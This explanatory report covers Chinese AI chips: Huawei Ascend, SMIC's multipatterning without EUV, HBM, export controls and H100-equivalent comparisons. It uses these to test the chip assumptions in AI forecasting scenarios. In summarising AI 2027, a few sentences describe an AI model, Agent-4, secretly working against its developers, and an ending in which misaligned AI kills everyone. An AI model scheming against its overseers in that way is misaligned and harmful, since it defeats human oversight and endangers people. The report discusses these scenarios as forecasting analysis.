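# Chinese AI chips and the scenarios that expected them to lag: Huawei Ascend, SMIC and the memory bottleneck

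## What an AI chip is made of and how a gap between countries is measured

AI chips, also known as accelerators, are processors specialized for the massively parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and its chips provided over 66% of the AI computing power in use at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. China's leading designer is Huawei, an electronics company whose AI chips are called Ascend. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's purchases of the best chips and of the machines for making them, and China has been building its own supply. Several widely read scenarios about advanced AI, including some in which AI systems take over, assume that Chinese chips stay years behind Nvidia's. Whether that is true depends a good deal on how the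 gap is measured.

### The parts and their makers

People use the word "chip" both for a single piece of silicon and for the finished device. A factory prints circuits on a round silicon wafer, then cuts it into pieces called dies. In an AI chip, the logic die does the arithmetic. Its speed depends on how many arithmetic units fit on it, how fast they run, and whether data arrives quickly enough to keep them busy. The process node, or generation of manufacturing technology ("7 nm", "5 nm" and so on), determines how densely transistors can be packed, which affects how many units fit.

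The data comes from high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. An HBM stack is a pile of DRAM dies, the same kind of memory used in ordinary computers, and it sits beside the logic die. Both rest on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. Its thousands of very short connections carry far more data per second than a link across a circuit board could, as Epoch AI explains in its comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. Data centers buy the whole assembly, which is called the package.

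A single logic die can't be much larger than 850 square millimeters, so designers put several dies in one package to get more computing power. Nvidia's Blackwell generation combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, also has two logic dies, but each is only about 400 square millimeters.

Nvidia makes almost none of this itself. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs), fabricates the logic dies of nearly all leading AI chips. It also mounts them beside the memory on the interposer, a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies CoWoS as the main bottleneck of late 2024 and early 2025. The HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which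 print the finest circuits and are made only by ASML, a Dutch company. The United States and its allies bar China from buying these machines.

Huawei relies on other companies to make its AI chips. SMIC, China's leading foundry, fabricates the logic dies with older deep ultraviolet machines. It has to expose a layer several times to get fine features, which lowers the yield (the share of dies that work). CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity.

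The two chains have not always been separate. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI, Huawei had bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through a front company, in breach of the controls. China therefore can't necessarily make every chip that Huawei designs, and a count of Ascend chips from 2025 overstates what Chinese factories alone could have produced.

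### The export controls, 2022 to 2026

On October 7, 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), license requirements for exporting advanced computing chips to China and chipmaking tools to its more advanced factories. The tool requirements covered factories making logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nm or below, DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. The Bureau would refuse licenses by default if such a factory was Chinese-owned. The tool restrictions took effect the same day and the chip restrictions on October 21.

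Nvidia responded with weaker chips for the Chinese market, the H800 and later the H20, which stayed under the thresholds. The 2022 rule had set thresholds for both a chip's performance and the speed of its links to other chips. On October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed threshold (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Supercomputing*, 2023). Starting that November, it restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density, which is performance relative to die area. The new rules also covered more types of chipmaking tools and extended the license requirement to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

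The United States restricted memory last. On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added HBM to its export controls, including foreign-made HBM that falls under US jurisdiction (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). It also added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and put 140 more organizations on the Entity List, the register of foreign parties that need a license to receive American technology. Exporters had until December 31 to comply with some of these controls, and Chinese firms spent the last months of 2024 stockpiling memory.

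Later changes have mostly concerned finished chips. Washington extended the controls to the H20 in April 2025 and partly relented later that year. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on sales to third-party data centers abroad. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule as a large increase in scrutiny.

### The H100-equivalent

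Analysts add up or compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Computing power here means operations per second, where an operation is a single multiplication or addition. A chip with twice the H100's rate counts as 2 H100e.

A chip's rate depends on whether it works on numbers that take up 16 bits each (the format FP16), 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (FP4). As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the throughput, but it also reduces precision. Developers have found that much of AI tolerates the lower precision, so each generation of chips is designed more for these smaller formats. Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025) lists FP16 rates, SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the FP4 rate of Nvidia's B200, and the remaining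 figures come from Epoch AI. All are peak ratings in trillions of operations per second, and a dash means that these sources give no rating.

| Chip | FP16 | 8-bit | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 989 | 1,979 | – |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 2,250 | – | 9,000 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 2,500 | – | 13,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2024) | 752 | 1,500–1,600 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950 (2026) | – | 1,000 | 2,000 |

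The H100 and the B200 follow the doubling rule exactly, but the B300 is 5.4 times as fast at FP4 as at FP16, where the rule predicts 4 times. So it is barely faster than the B200 at FP16 but 50% faster at FP4.

Across the Pacific the choice matters more. At FP16 the B200 is three times as fast as the Ascend 910C, which is the comparison that Blablová and Rahman draw. Let each of the same two chips run in its fastest listed format and the B200 is almost six times as fast. Even the order of Huawei's own chips can flip. At 8 bits the 910C outruns the newer Ascend 950, whose best figure is at FP4. (The 910C's 8-bit rate is for whole numbers, since it has no native FP8, and it is an assumption: You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, found no published figure and doubled the FP16 rate.)

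Sources account for this differently when they convert chips to H100e. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, uses "total processing performance", which multiplies the rate by the number of bits. The H100 scores about 15,800 at either FP16 or FP8, because halving the bits doubles the rate. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia divides a chip's FP8 rate by the H100's 1,979, except for the 910C, where it divides the FP16 rate by the H100's 989. You et al. use a chip's highest rating at 8 bits or more.

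The Ascend 910C is between about 0.76 and 0.81 H100e by all of these measures, and the Ascend 950 is about 0.5. The B300's value varies more. It is 2.5 H100e by its FP16 rate and 3.4 by Dean's score if the FP4 rate is used. Mistakenly dividing its FP4 rate by the H100's FP8 rate would give 6.8.

H100e figures also leave out memory, the links between chips, and software. The version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, against 8 for the B300. The two chips differ by a factor of 2 in memory bandwidth and 6.75 in FP4 rate. The memory factor may be the better guide for work limited mainly by memory bandwidth, such as generating text one token (a word or piece of a word) after another.

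### Five claims about being behind

"China is behind in AI chips" can mean at least five different things, and people often cite evidence for one to support another.

| Claim | What it compares | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | A country's best chip with its own earlier ones | Growth per year |
| Constant generation lag | The date of a Nvidia chip with the date of the first Chinese chip to match it | Years |
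| Compute gap per chip | The two sides' best chips on one date | Ratio |
| Gap in total output | All the computing power that each side makes in a year | Ratio |
| Share of the world's stock | The computing power in one country with everyone's | Percent |

A simple relation connects the lag in years with the gap per chip. Suppose the leader's best chip becomes *g* times as fast every year, and the follower reaches each level *L* years after the leader. The follower's best chip today then equals the leader's best chip of *L* years ago, and since that time the leader has multiplied its speed by *g*, *L* times over. Hence

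gap = *g*^*L*

The performance gap implied by a three-year lag depends on how fast the leader improves. Dean assumes that chip efficiency, meaning performance for a given die area, grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, which makes the gap 1.35³, or about 2.5. Performance per whole chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI, because dies and packages have grown too. At that rate the gap is about 4. If the frontier doubles every year, the gap is 2³, or 8. Converting a performance gap into years also depends on the leader's pace. A chip that is 8 times slower is three years behind if the frontier doubles yearly, and about seven years behind if it grows by a factor of 1.35.

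A follower with a constant lag improves as fast as the leader. With *g* = 2 and *L* = 3, when the leader's best chip goes from 100 to 200 to 400, the follower's goes from 12.5 to 25 to 50. Doubling every year to stay three years behind would be quite an achievement for a country without EUV machines. If the follower stopped improving, it would fall another year behind each year, and the gap would grow from 8 to 64 after three years.

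The gap can widen while the lag stays the same if the leader speeds up, because the gap is the factor by which the leader has improved over the length of the lag. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, while the gap per chip on paper grows from roughly 7 times in 2026 to about 17.5 times in 2027. At a lag of four years, a gap of 7 corresponds to the leader improving 1.6 times a year, and a gap of 17.5 to it slightly more than doubling each year. Huawei can therefore look steady if only the lag is quoted, or as if it were collapsing if only the ratio is.

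Total output depends on the number of chips as well as the performance of each. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million of its own, a ratio of about 4. In H100e the figures are 880,000 and 23 million, a ratio of about 26, because each Nvidia chip averages nearly seven times as many H100e. New factories could narrow the gap in output without making any single chip better. Despite the gap in total output, Huawei's chips now provide more of China's AI computing power than Nvidia's do, if rated speed is the measure, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

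A country's stock is all the computing power it has accumulated over the years, including chips it bought abroad or smuggled in. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. China's share is this high even though Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, because it includes many Nvidia chips. A country's share also depends on how fast the rest of the world's stock grows. Dean expects the world's stock to grow by a factor of 2.25 each year. At that rate, a country whose stock doubled each year would have eight times as much computing power after three years, but its share would fall from 12% to about 8%.

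A country's share of the world's AI chips depends on whether one counts the chips it owns or the chips it uses. Dean estimated that at the end of 2024 China's four largest technology companies owned 9% of the world's stock, while China as a whole used 14%. The second figure was higher mostly because he thought Chinese companies were using about half of the chips in places such as Malaysia and Singapore.

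## What the scenarios assumed about Chinese chips

*AI 2027* is unusually specific about Chinese chips. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI comes to surpass people at every intellectual task by the end of 2027. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads for most of the story, and a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, chases it. In one of the two endings, AI with goals its makers never intended kills everyone. In the other, a small American committee keeps control of the AI. Its stated aim was predictive accuracy, so it is fair to judge the scenario by its numbers.

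### Three years behind, with 12% of the world's computing power

In the chapter "Mid 2026", the AI chips China makes are about three years behind the best chips designed in the US and made in Taiwan. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, counting every AI chip in the country, including smuggled Taiwanese chips and older models it bought. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that China managed to "maintain" this share, so they expected it to stay roughly steady. The older hardware is harder to work with, and supply is unreliable. DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's.

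Nvidia's best chip in mid-2023 was the H100. A three-year lag in mid-2026 therefore means that Chinese chips have roughly reached the H100's level.

Kokotajlo and colleagues expected China to have 3 million H100e in mid-2026, up from 1.5 million a year earlier, and they explain in a footnote where the computing power comes from. The table shows how they divided the increase. Its last column is their H100e figures divided by their chip counts.

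| New chips in China, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Number | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2 million | 800,000 | 0.4 |
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 450,000 | 7.5 |
| Legal imports, such as Nvidia's H20 | about 1 million | 250,000 | 0.25 |

Two of the values per chip look odd. An Ascend 910C is worth between 0.76 and 0.81 H100e by the usual conversions, about twice the value in the footnote. The figure of 2 million most likely counts dies, since each 910C contains two. If it counts finished packages instead, Huawei's contribution would be about 1.6 million H100e, and China's share would be closer to 15% than to 12%.

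The value for the GB300 is somewhat high. A GB300 module joins two B300 chips to a CPU. Two B300s equal 5 H100e at 16-bit precision, or 6.8 using their 4-bit rate adjusted for the number of bits. At 5 H100e each, the smuggled modules would add 300,000 H100e instead of 450,000. The footnote may therefore undercount Huawei's chips and overcount the smuggled ones.

The total does fit the rest of the forecast. If 3 million H100e is 12% of the world's stock, the whole stock is 25 million. In the scenario's compute supplement, Dean forecasts that the world's stock will grow from 18 million at the end of 2025 to 40 million at the end of 2026, which puts it at about 27 million in mid-2026.

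The footnote also shows that the 12% depended little on Chinese chipmaking in the short run. Without the 2 million Huawei chips, China would still have 2.2 million H100e, or about 9% of the world's stock. The estimate also didn't assume that Chinese factories would make all 2 million, because Huawei was getting many of its dies from TSMC. Even if the claim that domestic chips are three years behind had been quite wrong in either direction, China's position in mid-2026 would not have changed very much. The claim matters more for later years, when smuggling would have to grow enormously for China to keep up with the rest of the world.

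### The projections for 2027

Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, with China's share staying roughly constant. He thought Chinese factories would be making chips in large quantities by then, but that the chips would still be around three years behind Nvidia's in quality. He expected SMIC to increase its output but remain years behind in efficiency. He also assumed that the United States would continue to enforce its export controls poorly, so smuggling would make up part of the shortfall.

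The forecast is demanding because China's computing power would have to quadruple in the eighteen months after mid-2026 to remain a constant share of a stock that grows this fast. The 2027 totals in the table below follow from percentages that Dean and the scenario give.

| Date in the story | Computing power in China (H100e) | Share of the world | In the national datacenter (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
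| Mid-2025 | 1.5 million | – | – |
| Mid-2026 | 3 million | 12% | – |
| February 2027 | 5 million | – | 2 million |
| August 2027 | 8.3 million | 10% | 5 million |
| December 2027 | 12–13 million | 12–13% | – |

The story's main piece of Chinese hardware is a national datacenter, the "Centralized Development Zone", which the government sets up at the Tianwan nuclear power plant in mid-2026. The government sends more than 80% of new AI chips there. The site already has enough electricity for what would be the largest single cluster in the world, but China needs at least another year to get the chips to fill it. By February 2027 the zone has 2 million H100e and draws 2 gigawatts. OpenBrain had 2.5 million H100e on the same amount of power in late 2025, spread over several campuses.

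These numbers reflect less efficient chips. The zone uses 1,000 watts per H100e in February 2027 and 800 in August. Dean's averages for the world's AI datacenters are 700 watts in 2026 and 550 in 2027, so the zone needs around 45% more power for the same rated speed.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe further handicaps in another footnote. DeepCent has to connect more chips, of lower average quality and of several different kinds, which strains the links between them. Its non-Nvidia chips can't run CUDA, the software most AI developers rely on. Training is therefore slower and fails more often. But Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that effort and testing can largely solve these problems. In their scenario, DeepCent uses a stolen American model to work on them, and within about a month its chips are almost as heavily used and reliable as those in the United States. After that, China's disadvantage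 is mostly one of quantity. This is a strong assumption about software, and the figure of three years doesn't convey it.

The estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power are inconsistent. The text of AI 2027 puts it at 12% in mid-2026 and 10% in August 2027. Dean gives "around 12%" in his summary, 14% for the end of 2024 and 13% for the end of 2027. A later reply to critics gives 15% for 2024 and the same share through 2027. Part of the spread arises because Dean's 14% also counts chips used abroad. The differences hardly affect the story, but they matter for judging the forecast. With a world stock of 100 million H100e, the difference between 10% and 15% is 5 million, more than China's entire stock in the scenario in mid-2026.

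Dean's figures for the share of computing power that China devotes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, don't agree either. For 2024 he gives both 20% and 40% of China's computing power, and both 3% and 2% of the world's. By the end of 2027 he puts it at 90% of China's and 12% of the world's. The Chinese AGI effort's share of the world's computing power therefore grows at least fourfold, while China's total share barely changes. Nearly all of that growth comes from moving chips into one project rather than from making better chips.

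### Why the authors expected the shortage to last

Many readers thought *AI 2027* underrated China. The AI Futures Project answered them in *Why America Wins*, which argues that computing power decides the contest.

According to the reply, the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China had 15% and everyone else had 10%. The AI Futures Project expected the five-to-one ratio between the United States and China to last through 2027, even with steady smuggling and growing production in China. To support this, it cited its own estimate that export controls made computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and reports that these companies were spending a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did.

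Multiplying the two gives a somewhat larger gap than the one in the reply. An American industry that spends four times as much as China's, and gets 1.6 times as much computing power per dollar, adds 6.4 times as much computing power in a year. If the existing ratio is 5, it should rise slowly. The reply's own inputs therefore point to a slowly falling Chinese share, closer to the 10% in the August 2027 chapter than to the 15% in the reply.

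The reply's answer to whether China could make up the difference at home was "Not quickly enough to matter by 2027." It said Huawei could design chips almost as good as the H100 but relied on TSMC to make the wafers, and tighter controls would limit it to what it could smuggle. SMIC had lower yields and made worse-performing chips. To catch up fully, China would need its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The reply also estimated that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 Ascend chips, needed about twice the wafer area and twice the memory area of Nvidia's equivalent to match its computing power and bandwidth. That estimate was for a system with Taiwanese wafers and Korean memory, and the reply said the disadvantage might grow with Chinese ones.

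The reply's dates for the 2030s depend on American policy. If enforcement stayed mediocre, China might make significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s. Robust enforcement that also covered equipment and components could delay full independence from foreign parts until the late 2030s. These are different milestones, so the gap between the dates doesn't measure the effect of enforcement alone.

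The AI Futures Project considered whether China could make up for its lack of chips with a two- to fourfold advantage in research talent, and dismissed the idea. In its model of AI research, even a thousandfold increase in the number of top researchers speeds up progress only 25 times, because they all have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. By this reasoning, having a few times as many researchers would hardly help. The forecast therefore depends heavily on chips. If talent or algorithms can replace more computing power than the model allows, a correct forecast of Chinese hardware could still lead to a wrong forecast of Chinese AI.

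In their reply, the authors argued that AI would take off before Chinese chipmaking caught up. They expected a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 without tighter controls, and agreed that China would be in a strong position if AI took off only in the 2030s.

That makes the chip forecast hard to separate from the AI forecast. The authors' median dates for an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company, faster and more cheaply than its best engineers, ranged from 2028 to 2030. They considered 2027 only the most likely single year. A median of 2030 means a 50% chance that such an AI arrives later, when, by the reply's own account, China might have nearly closed the gap in AI. *AI 2027* therefore describes the version of the future in which the chip shortage matters most.

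### What the shortage does in the plot

A shortage of chips drives most of what China does in the story. According to the AI 2027 summary, China's leaders see that they are falling behind, largely because they lack computing power, and respond by nationalizing AI research. Chinese companies begin to share ideas, then models and datacenters. Some officials discuss a blockade or an invasion of Taiwan. The pooled project eventually controls about 10% of the world's computing power, as much as a single leading American company. The United States as a whole has seven times as much as China by then, but OpenBrain has only about twice as much because American companies compete with each other and keep their chips separate.

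This is how the authors get from chips three years behind to models only months behind. A country with a small share can come close to the leader if it concentrates that share and the leader's country doesn't. According to the reply, AI companies also constantly learn from each other's publications, products and former employees, so no one keeps an advantage in algorithms for long.

With fewer chips, China trains weaker models, and because AI is now doing much of the research, weaker models slow that research down. So in February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. DeepCent no longer has to train such a model itself, but it still needs chips to run copies of Agent-2 and test the ideas they produce. By August it is moving at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly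 because it has less compute.

By then DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. Some want to stop using it until they understand what is wrong. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause could let China take the lead. The story then splits into two endings. In one, a joint committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to continue, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down.

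In the *AI 2027* ending where OpenBrain doesn't pause, DeepCent falls to three months behind, and the Chinese leader offers major concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning. Their lead makes a deal look unnecessary, but pausing alone looks dangerous because DeepCent is still close behind.

The other ending depends on Chinese chips even more. OpenBrain spends months replacing Agent-4 with a safer but weaker system and loses its lead. The president then has rival American companies sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share from 20% of the world's to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with AI that speeds up research 200 times, against 150 times for DeepCent's. America can afford to slow down because it has a large reserve of chips to call on and China doesn't. (The factor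 of five assumes that DeepCent can use all of China's 10%. A footnote puts DeepCent's actual portion in August at about three quarters of that, so the advantage might be nearer to seven.)

The plot of AI 2027 depends on China having a moderate shortage of AI chips. If Chinese chips had been as good and as plentiful as American ones, China would have had less reason to steal Agent-2, and America could not have regained its lead by merging companies. The argument against pausing would have been stronger, and the hopeful ending harder to reach. A much deeper shortage might have left DeepCent a year behind instead of two months, though not necessarily, because the theft also keeps it close. With that longer lead, the researchers who wanted to stop would have had an easier case to make.

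### Other scenarios

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put more stress on China's chances in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that China "isn't at all out of the game yet", and a section headed "China can be competitive" covers both computing power and algorithms. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to secure a healthy lead, which would have been much less urgent if China couldn't get enough chips.

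Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents two futures, and Chinese chipmaking is weak in both. In the first, China's chipmakers are still years behind in 2028, the gap in computing power is growing, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, because Chinese companies smuggle American chips, rent them in datacenters abroad, buy more of them under looser export controls, and train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). China even exports AI hardware in this future, because it can run its own services on American chips and sell its older chips to poorer countries.

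Anthropic's paper assumes a growing gap, while *AI 2027* assumes a roughly steady one. The paper cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls, compared with five times in *Why America Wins*. Anthropic argues for tighter controls and competes with the Chinese companies they would restrict, which is a reason to check its account of the present. But weak Chinese chipmaking doesn't clearly support its case, because a reader might conclude that the controls already work well enough.

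The compute forecast for *Europe 2031*, a 2026 scenario about Europe's place in the AI economy, starts from Dean's forecast but measures computing power by the electricity that datacenters use. In it, China's share of the world's total rises from about 11% in 2026 to 15% in 2031. Since the total grows from 30 to about 370 gigawatts over the same period, China's computing power would grow about 17-fold, from roughly 3 gigawatts to 56.

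Measuring by electricity overstates China's share of computing power, as the forecast acknowledges, because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. In H100e, the same estimate of China's current share is only about 5%. The two percentages imply that hardware in the rest of the world delivers about two and a half times as much computing power per watt. If that ratio held until 2031, China's 15% of the electricity would amount to about 7% of the H100e. That would be an increase from 5%, but still well below the 12% in *AI 2027*, which is also measured in H100e.

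A slowdown elsewhere could help explain the rise in China's share. *Europe 2031* expects a shortage of extreme ultraviolet machines to cut the growth of the world's computing power from about 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times by 2031. SMIC doesn't use these machines. If it kept expanding while the shortage held back everyone else, China's share would rise even if its chips came no closer to Nvidia's.

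In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* (2025), which borrows most of its technical assumptions from *AI 2027*, the gap instead stops growing because TSMC's engineers destroy their factory during a Chinese invasion, and neither China nor the United States can replace it for more than four years. Before the invasion, China relies almost entirely on older or smuggled chips. Its models catch up because it pools computing power and steals research, without much improvement in Chinese chipmaking.

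### Did anyone assume stagnation?

None of these scenarios assumes that China's chip industry stagnates. *AI 2027* assumes a constant lag, so Chinese chips improve as fast as Nvidia's. Epoch AI projects a similar lag of three to four years, so the scenario's figure is not especially pessimistic. Anthropic's "years behind" and widening gap are compatible with steady progress in China, and *Europe 2031* requires the amount of Chinese hardware to grow rapidly.

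In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, one analyst describes Huawei's chips as stalled, probably because the factories that make them are stuck at the 7 nm node. Designers can still add computing power without denser transistors by putting more dies in a package, as Huawei did when it combined two 910B processors to make the 910C, or by using more chips for the same job. Both methods use more wafers per unit of computing power, so they are limited by how many wafers SMIC can supply.

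## How SMIC makes advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography

The light in SMIC's best machines is too coarse for the chips it makes. A lithography machine, or scanner, shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The finest pattern it can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength:

smallest half-pitch = *k*₁ × λ / NA

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so half of it is roughly the width of a line. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The factor *k*₁ stands for everything else in the process and can't go below 0.25. SMIC's deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193 nm light and have a numerical aperture of up to 1.35, so their theoretical minimum pitch is about 72 nm. In practice, factories stop near 80 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light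 has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and with a numerical aperture of 0.33 the theoretical minimum is about 20 nm.

But the finest wires in N+3, SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, have a pitch of 32.5 nm. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) measured this pitch for SemiAnalysis in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* by cutting through a Huawei phone chip and imaging the cross-section with an electron microscope.

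### Getting fine lines from coarse light

SMIC makes finer patterns than its machines can print in one pass by using multipatterning, which builds up one layer of the chip in several rounds. In the simplest version, the factory prints every second line, etches those lines, applies a new coating and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. If each pass prints lines 80 nm apart, measured center to center, the finished lines are 40 nm apart. But the second set of lines has to land exactly midway between the first. If it is 4 nm off, gaps that should all be 20 nm wide alternate between 16 and 24 nm, and the narrow ones are more likely to short-circuit.

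A self-aligned version avoids this problem by taking the spacing from a thin film instead of a second exposure:

1. The scanner prints temporary strips, say 80 nm apart.
2. The factory coats them with a thin film and etches it from above, so that the film survives only on the two sides of each strip.
3. It removes the strips. Two thin walls now stand where each strip stood, and the pitch is 40 nm.
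4. It etches the wafer using the walls as a mask, or repeats the trick on the walls to reach 20 nm.

Engineers call one round self-aligned double patterning and two rounds quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC uses quadruple patterning for N+3's fins, the upright ridges of silicon that carry a transistor's current. SMIC prints strips 128 nm apart and gets fins 32 nm apart. The finest wires also appear to need quadruple patterning, while the next two wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nm, need only double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner found no wiring layer that needs more than double patterning in TSMC's N6, a process of similar density that uses EUV.

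The film can only produce long parallel lines. To turn them into a circuit, the factory has to cut them with further exposures, which brings back the alignment problem because each cut has to hit its own line and miss the neighbors. The film's thickness also sets the width of the lines, so small errors in thickness make the widths vary in a repeating pattern. The finest wires in N+3 alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide.

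Each exposure requires its own coating, baking, etching, cleaning and inspection. A scanner that exposes every layer three times can process only a third as many wafers. Every step also adds a risk that a dust particle or slight misalignment will ruin a die. If each extra step spoils one die in a thousand, a hundred extra steps spoil almost 10% of them.

### Is N+3 a 7 nm or a 5 nm process?

TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* notes that SMIC has published no roadmap naming its advanced processes. Outsiders know about them mostly from companies such as TechInsights, which buy Huawei's phones and take the chips apart. These companies found the first 7 nm-class process, N+1, in 2022. TechInsights wrote at the time, in *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*, that such chips could be made without EUV but that it expected SMIC's output to be very limited. N+2 appeared in 2023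 in the Kirin 9000S, with which Huawei returned to using its own chips in high-end phones. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that N+2 is said to be a close copy of TSMC's N7. N+3 followed in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030.

Sources disagree about what to call N+3. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* describes it as an enhanced 7 nm process meant to perform like 5 nm, while others call it "5 nm". These names no longer refer to the size of anything on the chip, so only comparing measurements can settle the disagreement.

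Chip designers assemble logic from standard cells, small blocks that sit side by side in rows. A cell's area is proportional to the row height times the gate pitch, the distance between neighboring transistor gates. Ahmad and Wagner give these dimensions for N+3 and for TSMC's N6, and estimate them for a possible N+4. The N+2 figures are calculated from the percentages by which they say N+3 shrank relative to N+2.

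| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | SMIC N+4 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch (nm) | 63 | 57 | 57 | 54 |
| Cell height (nm) | 252 | 228 | 240 | 198 |
| Finest wire pitch (nm) | 40 | 32.5 | 40 | – |
| Million transistors per mm² | 93 | 113 | 108 | 138 |

By density, N+3 is a very good 7 nm-class process. It is 5% denser than N6, TSMC's last refinement of its 7 nm family, and 18% less dense than TSMC's N5, whose density is about the same as the estimate for N+4. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) likewise calls N+3 a scaled evolution of the 7 nm class, significantly less scaled than the commercial 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. N+3's 32.5 nm wires are finer than the 36 nm wires in Intel's newest processors, but they only make short connections inside a cell, so they are a poor guide to the process as a whole.

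SMIC got much of its transistor density from layout. It shortens the cell by placing the electrical contact directly on top of the gate instead of beside it, which TSMC didn't do in N6. It also uses two fins per transistor, which makes the cell smaller but slower than a three-fin design. TSMC offers N6 customers both two-fin and three-fin cells, but Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the Kirin 9030.

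SMIC's N+3 process compares less well with newer processes on speed and power use than on density. The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier, and its fastest core draws 4.5 watts. One of Apple's low-power cores is 20% faster and draws 1 watt. Part of that difference is due to Huawei's core design. But N+3 is also slower than newer processes at a given voltage, and this matters as much as the number of transistors for AI chips, which run near the limit of their power supply.

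### The distance to TSMC

According to Epoch AI, TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, has 224 million transistors per square millimeter, twice as many as SMIC's N+3. Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay at about two until 2030.

SMIC's lag is less steady when measured in years. TSMC brought N7 into mass production in 2018 and N6 in 2020, so N+2 and N+3 each came about five years after their counterparts. N5 also dates from 2020. If N+4 first reaches an Ascend chip in late 2028, as Epoch AI thinks likely, the lag will have grown to about eight years. The ratio can still stay at two because TSMC has also slowed. From N5 in 2020 to N3P in 2024, its density grew by only about 13% a year, and at that pace it takes almost six years to double.

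The manufacturing lag is therefore longer than both the three years that *AI 2027* assumed for finished chips and the three to four years that Epoch AI estimates. Huawei has to make up the difference by putting more silicon into each package.

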